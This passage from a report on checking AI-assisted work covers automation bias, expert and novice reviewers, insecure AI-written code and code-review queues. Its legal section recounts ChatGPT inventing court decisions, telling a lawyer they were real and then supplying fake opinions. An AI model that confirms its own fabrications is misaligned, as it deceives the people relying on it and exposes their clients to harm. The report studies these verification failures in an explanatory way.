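Even if the owner clicks on the 15% and sees the formula =AVERAGE(D2:D4), nothing will look wrong, because the owner wanted an average margin. An accountant would notice that the formula gives a shop with 4% of the sales as much weight as one with 90%.

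A friend then mentions that the average should be weighted. The owner may think this is a technicality, and it would make no difference if the shops were the same size. The owner would have to work through the price cut again to learn that the weighting turns a profit into a loss.

The repair can fail too. If the owner asks for a weighted average and the tool weights the margins by profit instead of sales, the result is 9.6%, which is closer to the correct figure but still wrong. Even if the tool fixes this cell correctly, the same mistake may remain in the monthly sheets.

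If users look at the faulty cell 60% of the time and recognise the fault in half of those cases, they detect 30% of faults. A fault that a user notices but dismisses or repairs wrongly still reaches the next person who relies on the work.

### How people check unfamiliar work

People may want AI's help most in the subjects where they are least able to check its answers. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 researchers whose projects spanned two fields as they used ChatGPT for one to two weeks. Twelve were highly confident in their main field, but only four were highly confident in their second. They valued ChatGPT for explaining unfamiliar terms and background in the second field, where they were less able to verify its answers. They examined its answers more critically in their main field.

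More than half of the researchers surveyed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) said they checked AI-written code by running it. The shop owner's spreadsheet would pass such a test, because it calculates without an error message. Experienced programmers described much the same checks as beginners, but those with less than about four years' experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more. If both groups do check in similar ways, experts' advantage must come largely from what they notice while checking, although short survey answers may leave out a lot of what people do.

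Careful reading seems to help developers avoid accepting faulty code. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 25% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest said they skimmed it or ran it at once. More careful readers were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and less often found bugs in code they had accepted (−0.53). The answers are self-reported, so these correlations may arise partly because some respondents presented themselves as careful throughout.

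Professionals don't always focus on the riskiest parts either. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that they trusted routine template code and security-critical code about equally.

### When weak work looks good

Clumsy wording and missing sections used to be signs that a writer might not understand the subject. They weren't always reliable, but they helped busy people decide what to examine. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are unsound, and half of the unsound reports and a tenth of the sound ones are clumsily written. A manager who examines only the 18 clumsy reports will find 10 of the 20 unsound ones. If an AI tool polishes all 100 reports, the manager has to pick 18 at random and will find three or four unsound ones on average.

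AI tools can write just as fluently when they are wrong. In the consulting experiment described earlier, GPT-4 made even the wrong recommendations more persuasive.

Experts can use other clues to spot errors. In Ma and colleagues' employee-turnover task, the agent's flawed models typically scored above 90% accuracy. An experienced data scientist might suspect a mistake because the scores were so high, while a beginner would probably see them as a good result.

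Even experts can miss an error if they read only the text. After the main task, Ma and colleagues gave all 20 participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. More than half caught most of the errors that were visible in the wording. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software it was studying. But nobody caught an error that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. The text discussed a negative relationship when the correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero.

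### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied similar failures in control rooms and cockpits long before AI could write reports. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers who automate most of a job leave the operator to watch a machine that nearly always works, which is exhausting, and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises, so Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training.

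A programmer who spends the day reviewing AI-written code is in a similar position. Reviewing requires a good understanding of how programs go wrong, and programmers have traditionally learned much of this by writing programs and fixing their own mistakes.

Later researchers examined how people come to rely on machines too much. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this "misuse" of automation. They used "disuse" for the opposite mistake, such as ignoring an alarm because it has often been wrong.

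Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability justifies. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They were much better at catching failures when monitoring the engines was their only task.

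Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The shop owner makes the second mistake by accepting a 15% margin when the same row shows a profit of $65,000 on sales of $1 million, which is 6.5%.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also prone to complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings complicate the claim that novices are most at risk. Novices may see a fault without recognising it, but busy experts may also miss it because they don't check a tool that is usually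 reliable. Most of this research concerned instruments, alarms and decision aids, so the effects may differ in size when people check long documents or programs.

### Experts and novices using the same agent

Ma and colleagues studied how expertise affects the way people work with a coding agent. The 20 participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at one large technology company, five from each role. All used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' own ratings of their data-science skills. The experts were the five data scientists, two of the product managers and one software engineer.

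The researchers scored each finished analysis for completeness and validity (whether its methods were sound). To test understanding, they then asked participants how their model worked and whether it had the flaw described earlier, in which the agent builds the missing record of who left from the same data it uses to predict who left.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Had a fully working analysis with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
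| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Submitted models that had the flaw | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The novices completed more of the task, but the experts understood their work much better. The difference in validity was small, and the sample was too small to show that expertise caused it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, so knowing the subject did not guarantee it. Only two people recognised or deliberately avoided the flaw, and both were data scientists.

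Much of the difference came from how people directed the agent. Nine participants began by pasting in the entire task description, and their analyses averaged 82% for completeness and 51% for validity. Five others, four of them experts, explored the data first and divided the task into smaller parts. Their analyses averaged 18% for completeness and 65% for validity. During review, only four people questioned the agent's methods closely, and all were experts. Novices more often skimmed the result or asked the agent to explain it.

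People who were more involved in the work tended to understand it better (a correlation of 0.73) but produce less complete analyses (−0.59). One designer got a complete analysis after sending the agent two prompts, but scored zero for understanding and remarked, "To complete the task well is a different question entirely." Another designer spent the session asking questions and built almost nothing. An expert who understood everything finished only an eighth of the task.

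Two novices tried to get the agent to do the checking. One had agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked whether the result met all the requirements. Both ended up with analyses that had every section the instructions asked for but still rested on circular reasoning.

People's impressions of their own work also did not help much in judging its quality. Those who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result afterwards, but their work was no more complete or valid. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Ma and colleagues point out that the participants had described their normal jobs, but this task was unfamiliar to many of them.

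The thirty-minute limit probably made finishing and understanding conflict more than they would over several days. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Because no group worked by hand, the study cannot show whether the agent widened or narrowed the gap between experts and novices.

### Does access to AI widen the gap?

Debugging experiments suggest that AI does not always widen the gap between novices and experienced programmers. In one experiment from *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices did much better with AI, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Both groups could check their fixes with a tool that tries to prove a program meets its specification. Novices therefore did not have to judge alone whether a fix was correct, which may be one reason the AI helped them.

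Well-designed feedback can also help weaker programmers catch up. *RTMS* (2026) tested a system that gives people feedback as they debug. More expert programmers performed better in the group without this feedback, but the correlation between expertise and performance was not significant in the group that received it. Because the system was built to guide people through debugging, the result is only weak evidence of how a general chatbot would affect weaker programmers.

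AI can narrow differences in the work people produce without removing the underlying differences in skill. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), people with different levels of education worked on diagnosing and solving a business problem. Access to AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the more and less educated groups, but the more educated group still did better in a follow-up exercise without AI.

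An AI assistant does not necessarily help people understand code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants averaged 3.22 out of 4 on a comprehension quiz with AI assistance and 3.23 without it. Scores were high in both conditions, so a harder quiz might have revealed a difference. Participants' reaction times on a separate measure of mental workload were 11.2% slower with AI, which suggests that using the assistant took extra effort.

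The earlier experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs is better evidence that AI can widen a gap, because weaker businesses did worse with AI advice while stronger ones may have benefited.

### Programs with security faults

Security faults are easy to miss because an insecure program can do everything its user expects. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security tasks in three programming languages and let some of them use Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Those with access wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Participants who gave the model more context or rephrased their requests tended to get safer code, according to the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026).

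Later studies found smaller or mixed effects. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students and found that Codex increased critical security bugs by no more than 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security on harder problems but made no significant difference on easier ones. These studies used different tasks and kinds of fault, so they are not direct replications of Perry's experiment. The models have also changed. In a replication of a separate test, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the share of insecure code suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%.

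Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment with 44 professional developers. Each completed one Java task with Copilot, which used GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to get a user's permission to read information from a Gmail account. The researchers told all participants that they would assess whether each program was secure as well as whether it worked.

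On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But no program in the experiment was fully secure. In the connection task, for example, none of the programs checked that the security certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could impersonate the server. Copilot doubled the number of usable but insecure programs on the Gmail task, although it did not make the typical program less secure.

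Few developers realised that their code was insecure. They acknowledged it for 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two people raised security in their prompts other than by copying the task description.

The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing server checks. It gave no advice on several faults in the Gmail programs. One more request would have removed many faults, but a user has to know that working code can be insecure before they would think to ask for a review.

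### Learning less while doing less

People learn how a program works by writing it, which makes its faults easier to find. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one small program by hand, write another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked participants to find them without help.

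Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code written with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took about two minutes to search their handwritten code and half a minute longer to search the AI-assisted code. Writing the code took 25 minutes by hand and 14.5 minutes with AI. Even with the longer search, AI saved about ten minutes, although that does not account for the extra faults they missed.

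Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood the code less well. Ten participants admitted checking the code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and left any problems for "my future self". Each program was a single short function, and some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with larger programs.

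Relying on AI may also stop people from learning the skills they need to check future work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The programmers had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

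The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, with the largest difference on debugging questions. Programmers working without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught them how the library worked. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

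Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. The four who delegated all the coding averaged 19.5 minutes but scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the assistant write code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

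The experiment shows that AI can interfere with learning a new skill, but not that it weakens skills people already have. It covered one library and about an hour of work, and participants had no lasting reason to learn Trio. It also did not test whether participants with lower scores later missed more faults in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require less human involvement, but the experiment did not include agents.

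Longer-term evidence is mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied programmers on GitHub who lost access to ChatGPT. Novices' performance declined and did not recover after access returned, which suggests that they had become dependent on ChatGPT. But the study also found that access to AI tools helped intermediate programmers learn and share knowledge. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

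### Experts who did not check

Writers on AI-assisted research often treat expertise as the main protection against errors. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles and found that the skill mentioned most was knowing the subject and overseeing the AI's output. The review counted what people recommend and did not measure how many errors experts catch.

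Some lawyers have filed invented citations even though they had the training to check them. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research and had practised for about 30 years, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and the court asked for copies. Schwartz's side then submitted the text of supposed opinions, also from ChatGPT. The judge called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish" and imposed a $5,000 fine.

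Checking whether a court decision exists takes a search in a legal database and little legal skill. A lawyer's training helps more with the harder question of whether a real decision supports the argument. Schwartz's expertise could not protect his client while he relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own answers.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of court cases involving material invented by AI. Some of the filings came from lawyers and many from people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made in total, so these counts cannot show which group is more likely to miss an invented citation.

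## Code review when output grows faster than reviewers

Reviewers need time as well as knowledge to find defects. When programmers use AI to propose more changes than their colleagues can review, pull requests may wait longer, reviewers may read them less closely, or some changes may reach users unread. Studies published in 2026 found examples of each.

### How a review queue grows

Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day and its programmers open 8. The team has enough time to review everything, but the work does not arrive evenly. Five pull requests may arrive on one morning and none on the next, and reviewers cannot save a quiet hour for a busy day. The simplest formula for the average time a pull request spends in the queue, including the review itself, is:

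average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 arrivals a day, the average time is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. With 9.5 arrivals it is two days, so 19% more work makes the average pull request take four times as long. The average number of open pull requests, which is arrivals multiplied by average time, rises from 4 to 19. With 12 arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by two a day. After 20 working days the team would have 40 unreviewed pull requests, and clearing them would take four days even if programmers stopped opening new ones.

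The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around a fixed average and that reviewers never hurry. Reviewers do hurry when the queue is long, so the formula is a better guide to when delays will grow than to their exact length. Delays depend mainly on a team's spare capacity. If a team with the same capacity went from 4 pull requests a day to 8, the average time would rise only from a sixth of a day to half a day.

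AI can also reduce review capacity by making each change larger. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% and significant lines per change by 106%. Together, these increases mean about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. In the example, if larger changes cut the team's capacity from 10 a day to 9 while 8 still arrived each day, the average time per change would double to a full day.

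Faulty work makes the queue longer even when reviewers catch every fault, because a corrected pull request needs another review. If reviewers send back one in ten of the 8 daily pull requests, and each of those needs one more review, the queue receives 8.8 a day and each visit takes 0.83 days. If they send back two in ten, the queue receives 9.6 a day and each visit takes 2.5 days.

### Wait, hire, skim, automate or skip

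A team that receives 12 changes a day and can review only 10 has to change something unless the extra work is temporary. It can hire reviewers or have more of its programmers review code. To get the average time from submission to completed review back to half a day, it would need to be able to review 14 changes a day. New reviewers also have to learn the code before they catch as many defects as their colleagues do.

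Reviewers can also skim. If they spend half as long on each pull request, their capacity doubles to 20 and the average time falls to an eighth of a day. But on the random-search curve described earlier, halving the time can cut the detection rate from 86% to 63%. Skimming is hard to see in a team's records because a hurried approval looks the same as a careful one.

The team can have an AI tool review some of the changes, which is safe only if the tool is good enough at finding defects, or it can let some changes through without review. If 4 of the 12 daily pull requests skip the human queue, the remaining 8 take half a day on average, as before. Skipping the queue may do little harm if the 4 are spelling corrections, but a lot of harm if someone has misjudged which changes are trivial.

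### From commits to releases

If review and other human work limit how much software a team can finish, the gains from AI should shrink between the first draft and the finished product. Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They used Microsoft's records and public activity to identify when each one started using an AI tool. They then compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many people who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

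The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. The 30% comes from the other two kinds of tool.

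Developers may start using an AI tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing comparison developers who were equally active on the matching date, and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. The design is still weaker than random assignment.

The decline from 17.3 to 1.3 is also a poor measure of how much work gets stuck in review. Much of the decline occurs between lines of code and commits, before review starts, and may partly reflect AI tools writing more lines than a task needs. The drop from pull requests to releases is more relevant, but a release can contain any number of changes. A team that releases once a month will still have twelve releases a year if AI doubles the number of improvements in each one.

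### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with new effort. Pull requests, for example, need someone to review and merge them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames don't produce more bicycles. If it is infinite, either input can fully replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-made input and human effort, which is much closer to fixed proportions than to full replacement.

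When human effort stays fixed and the AI-made input grows by a factor of A, Demirer and colleagues' formula for the growth in output becomes:

G = [s·A⁻³ + (1 − s)]^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The share s measures how much the stage initially depends on the AI-made input. If s is 0.5, a 1% increase in that input raises output by about 0.5%. The equal share is an illustration, not an estimate from the data.

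With equal shares, doubling the AI-made input gives 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625 inside the brackets, and output rises by 21%. With unlimited AI-made input, the first term disappears and output rises by only 26%, so the first doubling provides about four-fifths of the possible gain. If people and AI were perfect substitutes, doubling the AI-made input would raise output by 50%, and output would have no upper limit.

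The gain shrinks again at every later stage that depends on human effort. If the output passed through a second stage like the first, even unlimited AI-made input at the start would raise the final output by only 10%.

In this model, doubling the AI-made input raises output by 21%, or by 68% if the team also increases its human effort at that stage by half. Programmers who spend less time writing code could supply some of that effort, but Demirer and colleagues held human effort fixed because they could not otherwise get a simple solution. They describe this as a significant simplification. According to Eastwood, Demirer recommends moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

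The researchers calculated the elasticity from the shrinking gains, so it does not prove that human effort limits output. Long-winded code or infrequent releases would also lower the estimate. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* raises the question of whether the gains shrink because of a lasting limit or because organisations have not yet adapted. The estimate does not settle this, and it would probably change if AI tools could take over more of the later work.

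According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but that verification, code review and security did.

### Longer reviews at more than 700 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on both code review and the work firms finished. The data came from Jellyfish, which helps software firms track their engineers' work, and covered 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The timing of adoption often depended on how long a firm's security checks and legal approval took, which makes the comparison fairer than if only thriving firms had adopted early.

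After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The effects of earlier assistants, which suggested code as people typed, were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues and epics that teams completed in their planning software. An issue is a single task, which a team closes once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Neither count changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, though a smaller gain is possible. Firms do not seem to have taken on larger tasks instead, because the predicted time for an average issue stayed the same.

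Meanwhile, reviews became slower and more demanding. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a report on the study by *Ars Technica*, gives these figures:

- The time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%.
- The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled.
- The number of comments per pull request rose by 35%.
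- The share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%.

The 49% increase includes waiting time, so reviewers did not necessarily work 49% longer on each pull request. In the simple queue formula, 23% more arrivals would produce a 49% delay if reviewers had previously been using about 59% of their capacity. For a team already using 80%, the same increase in arrivals would have raised the average time from half a day to more than six days. Most of the firms were therefore probably not close to an endless backlog, although the extra reviewers also helped.

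The increase in requested changes has at least two possible explanations. AI may have raised the defect rate, or reviewers may have become more suspicious and caught a larger share of the defects. Either way, programmers corrected these defects before the code reached users. In the earlier formula, each one therefore adds c, the time to repair a caught defect, rather than k, which is often much larger.

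Slow reviews alone cannot explain why firms finished no more features. If every pull request takes a day longer but the same number are merged each week, a feature arrives a day late and output is otherwise unchanged. Output falls behind only if some are never merged, if each feature needs more pull requests, or if reviewing and correcting take time away from other work. Chen and Stratton's model includes a drop in code quality as well as faster production, so the review bottleneck can come from both.

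Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of the study, suggested other possible reasons. Engineers might be spending the time they saved on extra testing or old technical debt, cautious firms might be using AI mainly for minor work, and business results might take longer to appear. The percentages above come from the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November revision with data up to August 2026.

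### A company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business-software company that publicly committed to a target, unlike most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

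The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, affected everyone at once, and could have been due to better AI models or something unrelated. Reviewers had to handle the extra work in either case.

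The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

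The percentages show only part of this change because the total number of pull requests also grew. The table below converts them to approximate counts, scaled so that the starting total is 100 and the final total is 310.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

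People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the extra pull requests received either an approval without comments or no human review. The number without human review grew about ninefold.

The company used several of the five responses at once. More people reviewed code, AI tools took over part of the reviewing, and many changes skipped human review. Near the end of the study, the company began automatically approving some pull requests with only an AI review.

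This also made the company's overall speed look better than the speed of its careful reviews. As the queue grew during 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first commit to merging. That figure fell in early 2026 because a smaller share of the work went through careful review. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and still took about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

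The firms that Chen and Stratton studied relied less on AI for review. Although 80% of them used some AI review by March 2026, AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments, according to Slashdot. More AI review may not be enough for reviewers to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try an AI reviewer.

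Murphy-Hill also interviewed 24 people. One difficulty for reviewers was that authors did not always take responsibility for AI-assisted changes. If an author has not read a change carefully, the reviewer has to do the author's checking as well as their own.

### Approval without comment

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. The share of silent approvals does not measure the detection rate, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong, or may discuss it in person or in a chat that the records do not cover.

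The change over time is harder to dismiss. Pull requests became larger and reviewers had more of them, so reviewers who were as careful as before should have written more comments each. It is possible, though, that the code had become cleaner or that the AI reviewer had already raised most of the problems, such as missing tests, leaving fewer comments for people to write.

Reviewers often approved changes silently before AI coding agents. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 code repositories and reports that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, the share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since early 2022, after changing little before then. In 509 cases, the approval came faster than anyone could have read the change. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more carefully, so it has a commercial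 interest in these results.

At the company, pull requests written with AI were no more likely than others to skip human review. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size made by the same author in the same month. After the target was announced, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of correction, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss or worked more slowly, but did not find many more faults that needed fixing. The reduction in review affected changes across the whole company, not only those written with AI.

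### Why revert rates can stay flat

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers did not have a higher revert rate after adopting AI. If reviewers had begun letting through many serious defects, the company should have had to undo more of its changes. The study covered more than two years and nearly 200,000 pull requests, so it is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

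LeadDev reports a similar result from a University of Chicago researcher's study of Cursor's coding agent. Companies that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, without a significant rise in short-term reverts. The result at the company with the target is therefore not unique to that company.

A flat revert rate is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because it leaves out defects that nobody notices or that the team fixes another way. Suppose 5% of merged pull requests contain a defect and the team reverts one in five of those, so the revert rate is 1%. If AI doubled the share with a defect to 10%, but also made defects so easy to fix that the team reverted only one in ten of those pull requests, the revert rate would still be 1%.

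The company's records give some reason to take this possibility seriously. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 2.1 times as many new features and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, which would be an improvement, or faults in new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records linking the fixes to the original faults.

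The researchers found that in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, but they did not check whether a fix concerned the same part of the code, and their test would have missed repairs by a colleague.

Some harm also takes longer than two weeks to appear. He et al. had no data on incidents or on how hard the code was to change, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers found lasting increases in complexity after open-source projects adopted Cursor. Teams may find it harder to revert a change once they have built other work on it.

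The number of reverts matters as well as the rate. At the company studied, estimated reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, so growth in output brought more repair work even though reverts grew more slowly than pull requests.

Incident counts come closer to measuring harm to users, and at least one company reports a drop. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at Imprint was merging four times as many pull requests as two years earlier. It also reports that incidents had fallen by 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical incidents by 78%. If Imprint counted incidents consistently, the fall is hard to explain by dilution, because the total number of incidents fell while output was rising. But this is one company's account of its own results, and the incident figures cover a much shorter period than the growth in pull requests. Without knowing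 what else changed, we can't say whether AI, better review or some other improvement reduced the number of incidents.

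## Defects that pass review and what they cost later

The flat revert rates in the last section mostly reflect problems that somebody noticed soon after a change. Other defects surface months later, when more work depends on them. Until then, the faulty work appears as finished in a team's records.

### The rework cycle

In the late 1970s the consultant Kenneth Cooper helped build a computer model of shipbuilding to explain why an American shipyard's contracts with the US Navy had cost far more than planned. The model centred on what Cooper later called the rework cycle. An ordinary project plan divides work into done and not done. Cooper added "undiscovered rework", work that everyone believes is finished but somebody will have to redo.

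In the model, a task leaves the to-do list when someone completes it. If the work is correct, the task is finished for good, but if it is faulty, the task becomes undiscovered rework, which progress reports still count as done. Weeks or months later somebody finds the fault, and the task goes back on the list. The second attempt may also be faulty, so people redo some tasks several times.

Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month and gets 20% of them wrong. Each fault goes unnoticed for three months, and redoing a task takes as long as doing it the first time. In a normal month, 20 old tasks come back, which leaves time for 80 new ones. The team then adopts a tool that doubles its output but raises the share of faulty tasks to 40%.

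| | Tasks completed per month | Old tasks redone | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Months 1 to 3 with the tool | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| From month 4 | 200 | 80 | 120 |

For the first three months with the tool, the only tasks that come back for rework are those the team did before it had the tool, and new work rises by 125%. Then faulty tasks done with the tool start coming back, and the gain in new work settles at 50%. A three-month trial would have greatly overstated the lasting gain. Undiscovered rework also grows from 60 tasks to 240. If redoing a task took twice as long as doing it the first time, the lasting gain would be 29%.

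Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick applied similar ideas to software in their 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics*. In their model, an undetected design error can produce more errors in the code that programmers build on it, so finding one error late may mean redoing several tasks. Teams that fall behind schedule also check less, which lets more errors through. These effects help explain why a project can seem 90% finished for months.

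The cycle occurs whenever faults return after a delay and take time away from new work. It does not depend on the disputed claim that late repairs take far more effort. How much the faults slow a real project depends on the defect rate and the length of the delay, which researchers have to measure.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The study estimated when each project adopted Cursor from the first commit of a file that stores instructions for the editor alongside the code. It matched 806 projects that had adopted Cursor by March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most were small, and half of the adopters had at most three contributors.

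The researchers compared how the adopting projects and their matches changed over the same months, up to August 2025. The comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affected all of them, but it cannot rule out that some projects adopted Cursor because they were about to start a burst of work.

Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines on average, and their number of commits did not change significantly.

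Two signs of lower quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program inspects code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 41%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

Many of the new warnings were about naming, style and leftover code, which users would never notice. In a sample of warnings that He and colleagues examined, new security warnings rose from about 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month, and new warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7. They considered the sample too patchy to draw conclusions about cause.

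#### Did technical debt cause the slowdown?

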